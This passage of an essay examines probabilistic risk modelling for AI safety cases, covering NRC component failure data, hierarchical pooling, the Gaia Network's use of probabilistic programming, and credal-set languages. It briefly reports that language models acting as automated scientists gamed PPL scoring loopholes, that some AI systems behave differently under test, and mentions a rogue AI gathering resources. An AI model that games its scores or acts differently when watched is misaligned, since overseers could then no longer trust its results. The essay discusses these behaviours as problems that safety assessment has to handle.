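The NRC keeps a risk model for US commercial nuclear plants and uses it in daily work, for example to check an operator's analysis when the operator wants to change its licence. Many of the inputs come from *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), which pools failure data from across the industry, mostly from 2006 to 2020.

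One entry is similar to the AI controller example. It covers the chance that a motor-driven pump that normally stands idle will stop within an hour of starting. The 1,305 pumps had 31 such failures in 378,369 hours. Ma and colleagues used empirical Bayes, with a correction for the uncertainty in the fitted values, and got a gamma distribution for the failure rate with α = 0.579 and β = 6,340 hours. Its mean is 0.91 failures per 10,000 hours, and its 95th percentile is 3.3 per 10,000 hours.

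If all the pumps had the same failure rate, 31 failures would place it between about 0.6 and 1.1 in 10,000, with 90% probability. The published distribution is far wider, from 0.007 to 3.3 in 10,000, because it describes how much plants differ. More data from the industry would let analysts describe these differences better but would not make them smaller. To narrow the range for one plant, the analyst needs data from that plant, which accumulate slowly. Ten average pumps would have run for only about 2,900 relevant hours over the 15 years. If none failed, the plant's mean would fall to 0.63 in 10,000, and if one failed, it would rise to 1.7 in 10,000.

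For rarer events, a plant's own record barely changes the estimate. Idaho National Laboratory (2007) published a gamma distribution for large losses of coolant in boiling-water reactors, with a shape of 0.5, a β of 71,400 reactor-years and a mean of 7 in a million per year. Forty years without such an accident would lower a reactor's estimate by less than 0.1%. No fleet has run for 71,400 reactor-years, so this figure cannot come from a simple count of accidents.

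Some of the lowest rates in the tables of Ma and colleagues are not based on failure counts. Air-operated valves had 35 small internal leaks in 1.1 billion hours, which gives a mean of 3.2 in 100 million per hour. For internal ruptures of the same valves, the mean is 0.64 in a billion per hour, a rate taken from the original analysis that their report updates. It is 2% of the rate for small leaks, and the ratio is the same for motor-operated, solenoid-operated and check valves. So even with more than a billion hours of data, the estimate gets below one in a billion only through a fixed ratio between leaks and ruptures. The ratio may well be reasonable, but a safety case that depended on it would need a separate justification for it.

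The width of a distribution is also partly the analysts' choice. Earlier editions sometimes used deliberately wide distributions so that a plant's own data would count for more in an update. The analysts dropped these because they led to "excessive uncertainty" in the final frequency of core damage. They also replace a fitted distribution if its mean is more than about 10,000 times its 5th percentile, using one based on industry totals that treats all plants as having the same rate. Both changes have sensible reasons, since the wide distributions were artificial or not credible, but they can make the final risk look more precise without any new evidence. A regulator would have to check such choices to know whether an estimate is precise enough for a limit.

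The NRC's models then use the component data to estimate the reliability of whole systems. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) used them with data from 1998 to 2024 to estimate the unreliability of emergency power at 93 reactors. Idaho National Laboratory publishes separate estimates for common-cause failures alongside the component data on its page *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*. According to that page, the laboratory planned the next update of the industry averages for around 2026, with data through 2025. Updating about every five years suits pumps and valves, whose designs change slowly, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period.

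### Which cases are similar enough to pool

Partial pooling assumes that the cases are exchangeable: apart from the differences the model records, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular case to be worse than another. Swapping the names of two sites before any data came in would not change the analyst's expectations, but the sites don't have to be identical. Bruno de Finetti showed that if a sequence of cases is exchangeable and could go on forever, it is equivalent to independent draws from an unknown common distribution. The gamma distribution in the model's upper layer represents this common distribution.

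Exchangeability is a judgement about what the analyst knows, so data alone cannot establish it. Analysts usually justify it on the grounds that the cases have the same design, do the same job under similar conditions, and have operators who define and report failures in the same way. If the analyst knows of a difference that matters, the model should include it, either as a separate group or as a variable that shifts the rate. The pump data from Ma and colleagues show how much including such a difference can change the estimate.

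| Pumps that stop while running | Failures | Hours | Mean per 10,000 hours | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven, normally idle, first hour | 31 | 378,369 | 0.91 | 0.007 to 3.3 |
| Motor-driven, normally running | 129 | 56,750,330 | 0.023 | 0.004 to 0.054 |
| Turbine-driven, first hour, all systems | 34 | 15,530 | 26 | 0.05 to 103 |
| Turbine-driven, first hour, auxiliary feedwater only | 18 | 10,670 | 17 | 11 to 24 |

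In the first hour of running, turbine-driven pumps fail 28 times as often as motor-driven ones. Normally idle motor-driven pumps that have just started fail about 40 times as often per hour as those that normally run continuously. Pooling them all as "pumps" would give an average failure rate that fits none of these groups.

Splitting the data can also make an estimate look much more precise. The range spans a factor of about 2,000 for all turbine-driven pumps, but only about two for those in auxiliary feedwater systems, which provide a backup supply of cooling water. Part of the improvement may come from grouping similar pumps. But Ma and colleagues also used industry totals for the smaller group, which meant assuming that all plants have the same rate, so part of the precision comes from this stronger assumption.

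Old data may not be exchangeable with new data. Earlier updates used records going back to 1998, but the 2020 update generally starts in 2006 so that the results reflect recent performance. Tests may also differ from real use. For relief valves, which open to release excess pressure, the analysts now count only real demands, not tests, because real demands better represent how the valves perform in place. Leaving out tests would be a much bigger problem for an AI developer, who may have little other evidence before release. But the reason to leave them out could also be stronger, because some AI systems behave differently when they are tested.

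An analyst can check exchangeability to some extent by leaving out one site, predicting its failure record from the others, and repeating this for every site. If the model keeps underestimating failures at sites with inexperienced operators, for instance, it should include operator experience. This check works only for differences that have already led to enough failures to notice.

One strong reason to pool data for the AI controller is that every site runs the same software. When the company releases a new version, the analyst can add a layer in which each version's average rate varies around a common average. But after five versions, the analyst has only five data points on how much versions differ, and a version with new abilities may be unlike any of the earlier ones.

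Sites that run identical software also share its flaws, so an unusual input that causes an unsafe command at one site could do the same at every site that receives it. The two-layer model treats failures at different sites as independent once their rates are known, so it would underestimate the chance of many failures in the same week. The analyst can add a shared term that raises the rate everywhere at once, but a long period without failures provides little data for estimating it. Attackers make the estimate harder still, because a method that works at one site can spread to the rest within days, and safe operation before then is poor evidence about the risk afterwards.

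## What is the case that existing probabilistic programming languages are enough?

The case rests on five premises:

1. A PPL can express any generative model that a computer can run.
2. Scientists in many fields already rely on hierarchical models.
3. People can share these models and improve them piece by piece.
4. Language models can write much of the code.
5. An approximate model in use is better than an exact one that never arrives.

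Kaufmann and Leventov make most of this case in their writing on the Gaia Network, where they also lay out a detailed plan for acting on it. If the premises hold, work on large world models can begin without new mathematics. It is harder to say whether the results would be precise enough for a risk limit, which depends mainly on the last premise.

### What a probabilistic program can express

A generative model is a procedure for producing the kind of data the modeller expects to see, like the few lines of code for the opinion poll. A PPL that allows loops, recursion and random choices about which code to run next can describe any distribution that a computer can sample from, and is called universal. Universal PPLs can model systems whose size nobody knows beforehand, such as a group of AI agents in which each agent may start others.

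Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, calls probabilistic programming languages "one good candidate" for the interpretable world models that Safeguarded AI needs, which should cover both physics and psychology. One example, written in the traffic-scenario language Scenic, models a driver who brakes when a pedestrian comes closer than some distance between 4 and 7 metres, with a braking strength that varies slightly around 0.8 of the maximum. The model takes about six lines, but it would be just as short with a distance of 1 to 2 metres, so a safety case would still need evidence about how drivers behave.

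A program can also contain a neural network. Staton describes work by Alexander Lew and colleagues, who treated a language model as a distribution over texts and asked for a continuation of "The Fed says" that used only short words. When they blocked long words as they appeared, the model would start a long word and be unable to finish it. Inference over the whole sentence favoured openings that could be completed. An analyst could similarly put an AI controller inside a model of a chemical plant and simulate the effects of its commands, even though the controller itself would remain a black box.

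The most popular languages give up some generality for speed. Stan, for example, does not sample unknown whole numbers, so the modeller must sum over their possible values. The Gaia software uses NumPyro, a PPL embedded in Python. In a draft whitepaper, Kaufmann describes its building blocks as arbitrary functions, provided they are differentiable, meaning that their output changes smoothly with their input. Fast inference algorithms need this because they follow the slope towards more plausible values. A circuit breaker that trips at a set current has no useful slope at that point. The modeller can replace the jump with a steep curve, but the program then describes a slightly different breaker.

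Research languages go further. LazyPPL, which Staton helped to develop, lets a program refer to infinitely many random numbers and computes only those it needs. An analyst could use it to sort incident reports into types of failure without fixing the number of types, which leaves room for a type that nobody has seen yet. But it can be easier to write a model than to learn anything from it. Staton lists as an open challenge what Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard fast algorithm for inference, would mean in a space with infinitely many dimensions.

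The premise about expressiveness is true of universal languages, but it is weaker support for the conclusion than it seems. The programming language C can express any computation, but that doesn't make correct software easy to write. The premise also applies only to models that define a single probability distribution, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to handle uncertainty that isn't expressed as probabilities.

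### Models already in use

Hierarchical models have a long record in epidemiology, agriculture and nuclear safety. In an older, large-scale example from particle physics, Etalumis (Atılım Güneş Baydin and colleagues, 2019) connected a probabilistic programming language (PPL) to Sherpa, a particle collision simulator that physicists had written in C++ for other purposes. The PPL supplied every random number Sherpa used, so it could steer the simulation towards collisions that would explain a given detector reading. The team trained a neural network on 1,024 supercomputer nodes to do the steering.

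Etalumis matters for world models because much scientific knowledge exists only as simulators. Modellers might never finish rewriting every simulator of a power grid or an epidemic in a new language, but connecting the existing code takes much less work. However, particle physicists have a well-tested theory and can check it against huge numbers of recorded collisions, while people who model an AI system's effects on a society have no such theory and no comparable data.

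### How the Gaia Network would work

Kaufmann and Leventov's design starts with a model that someone writes for local use, such as the plant geneticist's program for maize yields. The geneticist has two years of harvests from four fields. The fields with ordinary maize yielded 12 to 20 units, and those with the new strain yielded 33 to 41.

The geneticist then links the program's parameters to the shared ontology. A short annotation identifies one parameter as the percentage improvement in maize yield from CRISPR gene editing, and the rest of the code stays the same. If two teams define a quantity differently, someone has to write a translation between the definitions.

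When the program runs, the network pools the published results of other studies and supplies them as priors. The geneticist later adds the updated distributions to the pool for the next study but keeps the raw data private. Each participant decides how much weight to give each study, perhaps based on its author's record or on how much it has improved the participant's own predictions. Two participants can therefore receive different priors for the same parameter, at least until they agree on whom to trust.

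The pooling rule affects risk estimates. Kaufmann and Leventov describe a pooled distribution as one whose parameters, such as its mean and variance, are weighted averages or similar combinations of the parameters from each study. Suppose one study puts the failure probability of a software monitor at 1% and another puts it at 9%, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. With equal weights, the pooled distribution has a mean of 5% and the same narrow spread, so it gives almost no probability to either study's estimate. An equal mixture of the two distributions would have the same mean but a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Kaufmann and Leventov reply that two separate peaks usually mean the parameter covers two different things and should be split. That is sensible, as long as someone notices the disagreement before the averaging hides it.

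The network must also avoid counting evidence twice. At the new chemical site with the AI controller, 2,000 hours without an unsafe command lowered the estimated rate to 0.71 in 10,000 per hour. Suppose the site publishes this estimate, a second site adopts it as a prior and republishes it, and the first site then treats the republished estimate as new evidence. The same 2,000 hours would lower the estimate again, to 0.56 in 10,000, with no new data. The Gaia design records where each update came from, so it should be possible to subtract evidence already used. Researchers can also switch off the shared priors to see what their own data contribute.

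Decision engines, the tools that query the network about possible actions, are the part of the design that bears on safety. Yoshua Bengio had proposed an "AI scientist", a large probabilistic world model that would check every high-stakes action an AI agent wants to take. Kaufmann and Leventov argue that decision engines could do this job by drawing on many smaller models. In its simplest form, the calculation is an average over the candidate models:

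P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(model | data) × P(harm | action, model).

Suppose an AI system that manages a reservoir proposes to hold back more water before a storm. Under one model, which has 90% of the weight, the chance of a flood is 1 in 100,000. Under a second model, which has the other 10%, it is 100 in 100,000. The weighted average is about 11 in 100,000, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the second model. If the second model's weight were 1%, the average would be about 2 in 100,000.

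The answer therefore depends heavily on how much weight an unpopular model gets. In the Gaia Network, participants choose the models that predict best for them. This works well for ordinary weather. But if both models predict ordinary weather equally well, years of such data won't change their relative weights, and the estimated flood risk will still reflect the initial assumptions.

### What Kaufmann claims about safety

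According to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars*, Kaufmann presented the idea in one of the first talks of a monthly series on AI with quantitative safety guarantees. In the abstract, Kaufmann predicts that billions of powerful AI agents will soon work in industry, defence and other high-stakes sectors, and that their interactions will amplify hidden catastrophic risks. Gaia is meant to be a decentralised, crowdsourced "safety oracle" that "gains from diversity to converge on truthful and useful safety guarantees". This claim is stronger than the written proposal's, in which decision engines only estimate probabilities approximately.

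*Gaia Network* argues for convergence in two parts that support each other. If participants can filter out bad contributions, ordinary Bayesian updating will gradually correct the errors in what remains. If the network already contains a good deal of truth, filtering becomes easier because bad models stand out against good ones. Nobody can delete earlier contributions, so an attacker can add noise but cannot destroy knowledge, and participants can later lower the weight of a source that proves unreliable. Kaufmann and Leventov compare this to how open-source software improves. They call the argument heuristic and say that the evidence for it is so far indirect.

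Kaufmann and Leventov also expect many small models to be harder to fool than one large model, because each is regularly tested against reality with little delay. A farm model is tested every season, but a model of a rare catastrophe may go untested for centuries, and neither half of the argument helps much while there is nothing to observe. Updating also cannot fix a model that leaves out the true explanation. Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge this in a footnote, warning that an overly rigid model locks its user into mistaken assumptions that no evidence can remove. They propose using further models to compare and revise the structure of the first ones.

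### The Fangorn prototype

Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a demonstration called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. Each Fangorn node handles one piece of land. It selects a suitable model and data sources, infers the model's parameters, predicts the land's future condition and, where the model allows, recommends what to do. Nodes then exchange their inferences, so the farms pool information in a hierarchical model without sharing their data.

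The main partner was Savimbo, which manages community farming and conservation projects in Colombia. The team used ChatGPT with GPT-4 to turn expert advice, scientific literature and field reports into model code in a language based on NumPyro. The model combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data to assess each project's past and expected performance for donors, investors and buyers of environmental credits.

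The whitepaper also describes how the software stores a signed record of the model, the data and the resulting estimates after each round of inference. Auditors might like this because others can reproduce a calculation or check a random sample of calculations, which would make it hard to report a figure that the model did not produce. The record falls short of the certificate Dalrymple and colleagues want, because repeating an approximate calculation does not show how far its result is from the right answer.

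In a comment on the proposal, Kaufmann wrote that the pilot worked so well that its users kept calling to ask for a finished product. Digital Gaia had not built one because it lacked the funds. It also had not fully built or tested the design's market for participants to trade knowledge or its models of whom to trust. Kaufmann considered these unnecessary for a small, controlled pilot.

Fangorn shows that a small team could use an existing PPL to connect local models, pool their estimates and produce something that people wanted. Kaufmann and Leventov do not report how accurate its predictions were. Even high accuracy would be little evidence that the approach can estimate the risk of rare catastrophes, because Fangorn assessed farms, where the relevant quantities change every season and someone can go and measure them. The missing trust models also matter more for AI safety than they did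 in the pilot, because a company that reports on its own system has a strong interest in a low risk estimate.

It is unclear what became of the project. When the proposal appeared in December 2023, Kaufmann and Leventov were planning a full paper, an engineering roadmap and a research roadmap. A directory kept by ErUM-Data-Hub, a German hub for data-intensive physics, lists a group called the Gaia Lab that wants to build a safe global network of world models to reduce cascading catastrophic risks from AI agents. The group's aims are very similar to the project's, and its methods include active inference, the theory behind Kaufmann's design, but no link between the two has been established.

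### Language models as modellers

After the praise for PPLs, Staton asks, "Who writes it?" A world model that covers physics and psychology would need far more code than the few specialists in the field could write by hand. Fangorn's use of GPT-4 was an early answer, and language models have become much better at programming since.

In 2025, Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues tested whether a language model could write a suitable probabilistic model for a new situation. They gave it short invented stories about sports contests. For each story, it wrote a probabilistic program, and an inference algorithm used the program to answer questions about the athletes. These answers were closer to people's judgments than those the same language model gave directly or after reasoning step by step. The program presumably helped because all the answers about a story had to follow from one consistent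 set of assumptions. But the test measured agreement with people, who can be badly wrong about probabilities.

In the same year, Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues developed PoE-World, a method for modelling video games. Language models write many short programs that each predict one aspect of a game, such as what happens when a ball hits a paddle. The method then learns from observed play how much weight to give each program, and combines them into one probabilistic world model. Using a model learned from a few observations, an agent could plan in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, including on levels it had not seen. This supports the idea that a world model can be built piece by piece. But a bad prediction in a game becomes apparent within seconds, and the developers can replay the game as often as they like.

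ProbComp (2026), a research project on probabilistic computation, aims to scale up probabilistic programs as others have scaled up neural networks. Engineers would write part of the code, software would learn part of it from data, and the rest would come from descriptions in ordinary language. The project argues that people can design, debug and test such programs in modules, and that the programs can report their uncertainty. If so, they would have an advantage over neural networks as world models, because a reviewer could reject one module without throwing out the rest.

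A language model that writes the code may learn to cheat. Probabilistic programs are often scored by the probability they give to the observed data. Stan and PyMC, another popular PPL, both let the programmer add any number directly to that score. Experts use this feature for legitimate purposes, but it can also give a program a high score without the program explaining the data. Language models working as automated scientists have exploited such loopholes in ordinary PPLs. Automatic checks can help. One for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits collected during its development and accepted a program that didn't cheat.

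Such checks work by forbidding some of what the language allows. The programs a regulator could safely accept from an AI system would therefore come from a more limited language than the one in the first premise, which weakens the argument from expressiveness. The case for existing tools still holds, because the restricted languages are versions of PyMC and Stan. Even a valid score doesn't show whether the model is right about events that are absent from the data. If a language model wrote 100,000 lines about how people respond to a failing power grid, a human expert would still have to judge whether those lines are plausible.

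### Would anyone use the network?

Agustín Covarrubias, who spent about two hours reading the two Gaia posts, was "deeply skeptical". He argued that to succeed, the network would have to change how scientists plan, fund and publish research, then persuade businesses to base decisions on it, all before AI became dangerous. He added that most scientists barely know Bayesian methods, and that the first to join would get little in return because the network would be nearly empty. He also asked why the companies building the most advanced AI would accept such a system.

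Leventov agreed that the Gaia Network plan was very ambitious, and that its chances of success and of uptake by human decision-makers were low. Leventov defended it mostly by comparing it with Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, the wider plan from which Safeguarded AI grew. Leventov argued that Dalrymple's plan is unworkable unless AI can automate at least 99% of the technical work of translating current science into a new mathematical language. The Gaia Network would also need a lot of help from AI, but less. Few scientists use Bayesian methods, but perhaps a hundred times fewer have heard of the infra-Bayesian methods in Dalrymple's plan. AI companies might be convinced that the Gaia Network approach is safe, or come under economic pressure to adopt it. Leventov noted that every plan for AI safety faces the same problem of getting these companies to adopt it.

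These replies make the Gaia Network look more feasible than its rival, but they don't show that it is feasible. Leventov also argued that once enough companies use explicit models, linking them will be so beneficial that something like the network will emerge almost by default. Covarrubias thought this relied on many hidden premises and said that a convincing working demonstration could settle the matter. By the end, Covarrubias accepted some of Leventov's answers but still doubted the project was feasible.

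Another reader asked what the network would add for someone who could already build a farming or finance app without it. Leventov conceded that it would add little or nothing at first, and preferred that companies build separate apps before anyone pushes for a common standard. Kaufmann argued that too little money goes into conservation because farmers and buyers of carbon credits lack assessments that both sides can check. Farms would therefore benefit from a verifiable model on the first day, and its estimates would improve as others joined.

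Supporters of new mathematics have not demonstrated their approach either. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "vaporware". Another replied that this was unfair because the paper defining the approach was less than a year old and funders were already paying for projects to test it.

Most of the objections about adoption concern the network, which a single safety case does not need. The company with the AI controller could write a hierarchical model of its own sites in PyMC now, without persuading any other company to take part. It would lose evidence from elsewhere, which could help a lot with a new product that has a short record. But the Gaia Network's popularity, or lack of it, would not show whether PPLs are adequate or whether the network's risk estimates are right.

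Existing languages also have the practical advantage of tools that people have already built around them. Leventov argued that PyMC models in an interactive notebook could be just as illustrative as models in Squiggle, a small language designed for quick estimates with uncertain numbers, and that the notebook software already offers free hosting, sharing and an AI assistant. A new language for world models would need similar support built from scratch.

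### An approximate model now or an exact one later

Kaufmann and Leventov's main argument for starting now is that institutions assess large risks poorly. Government agencies, regulators, companies and think tanks each do their own analyses and share little. Even a rough network of connected models would improve on this, they argue, while a stricter system might not be ready before AI becomes dangerous. An incomplete network could also make it harder for a rogue AI to gather resources unnoticed, but only if much of the economy ran through it. Leventov considers such wide adoption unlikely without much cheaper AI labour.

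The strength of this argument depends on what people use the model for. Suppose it puts the yearly risk of one design at 5 in a million and of another at 40 in a million, and both figures are ten times too low. Someone choosing between the designs will still pick the safer one. Now suppose a regulator uses the model to check the designs against a limit of 100 in a million. Both would pass, although the true risk of the second is 400 in a million. The approximate model is clearly better than guesswork for comparing designs, but for checking them against a limit it could be worse than no model, if the regulator would otherwise have refused permission or demanded more safeguards.

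A developer could guard against such errors by making the model deliberately pessimistic. But the developer would need a reason to believe the model is pessimistic enough, and its usefulness for everyday decisions does not provide one.

Kaufmann and Leventov leave open whether today's methods will always be enough. In a footnote, they say they are open to Dalrymple's argument that infra-Bayesian methods, which reason with sets of probability distributions, may prove critical for combining judgments about risk. They would start with ordinary Bayesian models, develop infra-Bayesian ones in parallel, and gradually switch over when the new software is ready. Even if that software is never finished, they think a "mere Bayesian" network would leave the world safer than no network.

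Replacing the software might be harder than it sounds. New software could read the old entries, because a single distribution is a special case of a set. But it would treat every entry as exact, even those given a single distribution only because the old language required one. Someone would have to go back and check how much of that precision the evidence supported.

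## Is one probability distribution enough, or are sets of distributions needed?

Supporters of new modelling languages say the first gap in existing tools is that an ordinary probabilistic program defines only one distribution. They want programs that can also represent a set of distributions, for cases where the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Researchers have now built such languages for small programs with a finite number of outcomes, partly by extending existing languages. Some Bayesians reply that ordinary methods can also give cautious answers if the analyst uses the worst plausible theory instead of averaging over theories.

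### Models that allow too much

Ammann argues that a safety guarantee needs a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that includes everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If harm is rare enough in every case the model includes, it is also rare enough in reality, and the extra cases can only raise the bound on risk.

One of Ammann's examples is a screening test for dangerous DNA. Screeners could check each of a new virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could help the virus get in. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. Screeners could do this even though nobody could predict exactly how ill the virus would make a particular person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts as a consequence of using a cautious model.

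A single distribution rarely gives this kind of protection. If a modeller assumes that operators ignore an alarm 2% of the time and the true figure is 3%, a bound proved in the model may be false. A model that allows any figure from 1% to 5% includes the true one. A model that lets people do anything is also sound, but it cannot rule out any disaster that people could cause.

### Credal sets

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses this urn, which comes from a famous paradox about how people bet, to introduce credal sets. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, all treated as possible. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Here, every distribution gives red a probability of 1/3, and the distributions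 differ in how they divide the other 2/3 between green and blue.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Green and blue each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, but "green or blue" has a probability of exactly 2/3. Listing only the separate ranges for green and blue would lose this fact, so a credal set can hold more information than a list of ranges.

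In a safety case, the upper probability of the harm is the figure to compare with the limit, because the true risk cannot exceed that probability if the true distribution is in the set.

### A hazard known only to within a factor of 1,000

Suppose the evidence puts the yearly probability of an accident between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the limit is 2 in 10,000. An analyst who has to supply a single distribution might spread the probability evenly over the logarithm, so that each factor of ten in the range gets a third of it. For a range from a to b, the mean is then

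(b − a) / ln(b/a),

or about 1.4 in 10,000, which passes. The upper probability is 1 in 1,000, which is five times the limit, so it fails.

The case for passing is that the average is the right figure for someone who faces many separate risks of this kind. If a regulator approved a thousand such systems, and their true probabilities were spread evenly on a log scale, the average would predict the total number of accidents well. About 77% of the systems would be below the limit, but a regulator who went by the worst case would reject them all. Worst cases also add up, so ten hazards with the same range have an upper bound of about 1 in 100, which would be accurate only if all ten were at the top of their ranges.

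The case for failing the system is that no evidence supports spreading the probability this way. An analyst who spread it evenly over the accident probability itself, rather than over its logarithm, would get a mean of 5 in 10,000, and the system would fail. The logarithmic prior can also make the system look safer when the analyst knows less. If the analyst admitted that the accident might be as rare as 1 in a billion, the mean would halve to about 0.7 in 10,000, although the worst case would be unchanged.

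If the developer claims that the risk is below the limit, failing is the better verdict, because the evidence allows for a risk five times the limit. This doesn't mean the system is dangerous, and the average may still be the better guide for choosing between two designs. Using the worst case also requires judgement, because the result depends entirely on the top of the range. If an expert chose 1 in 1,000 because it was a round number, the verdict is no more reliable than that choice.

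### Why the order of the lines matters

This kind of uncertainty is surprisingly hard to add to a programming language. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two lines of code. One line flips a fair coin, and in the other an adversary chooses heads or tails. If the adversary chooses first, the choice matches the coin with probability exactly one half. If the adversary chooses after the flip, the choice can depend on the coin, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

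The coin might decide which of two laboratories an inspector visits, and the bit might be the laboratory where someone hides forbidden work. If the person has to choose a laboratory before the flip, the inspector finds the work half the time. If the person sees the inspector's schedule before choosing, the inspector may never find it.

In an ordinary PPL, a programmer can swap two lines that don't use each other's results without changing the distribution the program defines. This is no longer true under the usual way of adding unknown choices, which gives each program a convex set of distributions. Moving a line to tidy the code could change a probability from exactly one half to anywhere from 0 to 1. Two teams writing separate parts of a model would also have to agree on whose part runs first, even if the parts are unrelated.

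### Naming the unknown choices

Liell-Cock and Staton (2025), in *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, wanted a language that keeps the ordinary rules for editing code. Programmers should be able to swap unrelated lines, delete unused ones, and move a line in front of an if-then-else when both branches start with it.

Liell-Cock and Staton show that these rules cause problems if unknown choices have no labels. In their example program, a fair coin picks one of two branches. The first branch returns red or green, the second returns red or blue, and an unknown choice determines which. In one version, the same unknown choice applies in both branches, so green and blue are always equally likely. In the other, each branch has its own unknown choice, so the result could be half red and half green, with no blue. If green scores 10 points and blue loses 10, the expected score is exactly 0 in the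 first version but can be anywhere from −5 to 5 in the second. Yet applying the rules one step at a time can turn either version into the other.

Their solution is to name each unknown choice. Choices with the same name are a single choice, even in different branches, and choices with different names can vary separately. In the coin example, a bit with one name cannot depend on the coin, so the probability of a match is one half whichever line comes first. To model someone who sees the coin, the programmer uses one name for the choice after heads and another for the choice after tails, and the probability of a match can again be anything from 0 to 1. The programmer now has to state what the other person can see, which previously depended on the order of the lines.

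Liell-Cock and Staton prove two main theorems about this language. First, joining two programs never produces a larger set of distributions than it would under the usual approach, and sometimes produces a smaller one. The usual approach doesn't record which choices were the same, so it has to allow for them to differ. Second, the theory can't be simplified by treating more programs as equal, because that would either equate programs with different sets of distributions or break the rules for joining programs.

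Tighter bounds help a safety case only if the programmer names the choices correctly. If the programmer gives a single name to a choice that an attacker makes after seeing the coin, the computed probability will be exactly one half, even though the true probability could be 0. The theorems cannot be used to detect this mistake, because it concerns what the attacker knows.

The 2025 language was also very small. It had no loops, in which the number of unknown choices could grow without limit, and it covered only finite sets of outcomes, which excluded continuous quantities such as temperature. How to learn from data in such a language was an open question. The Safeguarded AI programme helped fund the work, and Staton, who has also recommended PPLs for world models, co-wrote it, so the two camps overlap.

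### Two working languages

In 2026, Liell-Cock and Staton provided a way to do inference for programs with a finite number of outcomes. Their language, IMP, runs inside the general-purpose language Haskell. It builds on a method from existing PPLs such as Dice, which turn each coin flip into a variable in a decision diagram, a compact chart of which flips lead to which results. Ordinary flips have fixed probabilities, but IMP leaves the probabilities of the unknown choices blank. To find the lower and upper probabilities, it tries every combination of 0s and 1s in the blanks.

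In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. IMP finds that the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. Its exact method takes twice as long with each extra unknown choice. IMP also has two faster methods, but one gives looser bounds and the other may miss the worst case.

*noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) extends Dice itself. Its unknown choices are unnamed, and each can depend on everything that has happened so far. This suits the paper's example, in which a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle starts on the left of the runway. At each of three time steps, its driver goes either slowly, with a 50% chance of moving one place to the right, or fast, with a 75% chance. A sensor reports the correct position at least 90% of the time, and its three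 readings suggest that the vehicle has crossed. The probability that the vehicle is still on the runway could be as high as about 3.6%.

A modeller with an ordinary PPL might replace the driver's choice with a fair coin, which would give about 2.2%, well below the worst case of 3.61%. Gürtler and Kaminski warn that there is no limit on how far this shortcut can underestimate the worst case. Assuming that the driver always goes slowly gives 3.55%, which is closer but still slightly too low. The worst driver goes slowly at first but speeds up in the last step if the vehicle has not yet reached the runway, so no single speed gives the worst case even in this tiny model.

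Both languages build on existing PPL technology to handle unknown choices. But noDice cannot handle loops, unbounded numbers or continuous distributions, and IMP's inference is also for discrete programs. The hierarchical models that supply failure rates depend on continuous distributions, such as the gamma distribution for the AI controller's sites. To use these languages, a modeller would have to divide each continuous quantity into steps and show that this did not hide any of the risk. The languages are currently better suited to combining failures in a safety case than to estimating how often each one happens.

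### Learning from data with a set of distributions

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it and then find the new lowest and highest probabilities. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(H) P(E | H) / [P(H) P(E | H) + (1 − P(H)) P(E | not H)].

*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) derives exact bounds on P(H | E) when P(H), P(E | H) and P(E | not H) are all given as ranges. P(H | E) rises with P(H) and P(E | H) and falls with P(E | not H), so the upper bound uses the highest values of the first two and the lowest value of the third. The lower bound uses the lowest values of the first two and the highest value of the third.

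For example, an assessor might think there is a 1% to 10% chance that a controller is defective. A defective controller passes a certain test 5% to 20% of the time, and a sound one passes 95% to 99% of the time. If the controller passes, the chance that it is defective falls to between 0.05% and 2.3%. If it passes a second, independent test of the same kind, the chance falls to between about 0.003% and 0.5%. The upper bound, which is compared with the risk limit, falls each time. But the ratio between the bounds grows from 10 to about 190, because each update adds the uncertainty about the test again.

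Edalat and colleagues also define conditional probability for credal sets over continuous quantities and for events that an observer can describe only partly. Their theory therefore covers much of what the 2025 language left out, but a working language would still need algorithms fast enough for realistic models.

If the set is too wide, the upper bound may never improve. In the example with the range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a very cautious analyst might allow every prior on that range. One of these priors puts all its weight on 1 in 1,000, so the upper probability would stay there after any amount of safe operation. By contrast, after 10,000 years of combined operation without an accident, the mean under the logarithmic prior would fall from 1.4 in 10,000 to about 0.25 in 10,000. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem because the assessor commits to at least one belief.

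### What infra-Bayesianism adds

Updating each distribution separately can also make a cautious person abandon a sensible plan. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue, so a bet on "green or blue" wins with probability 2/3. A bet on "red or blue" might win with a probability of only 1/3, so a cautious person prefers the first bet. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't blue. The lowest possible probability is now 0 for green and 1/3 for red, so the same person wants to switch to the second bet. But blue would have won both bets, so ruling it out seems a poor reason to switch. An AI system that reasoned this way might depart from a plan that a verifier had already approved.

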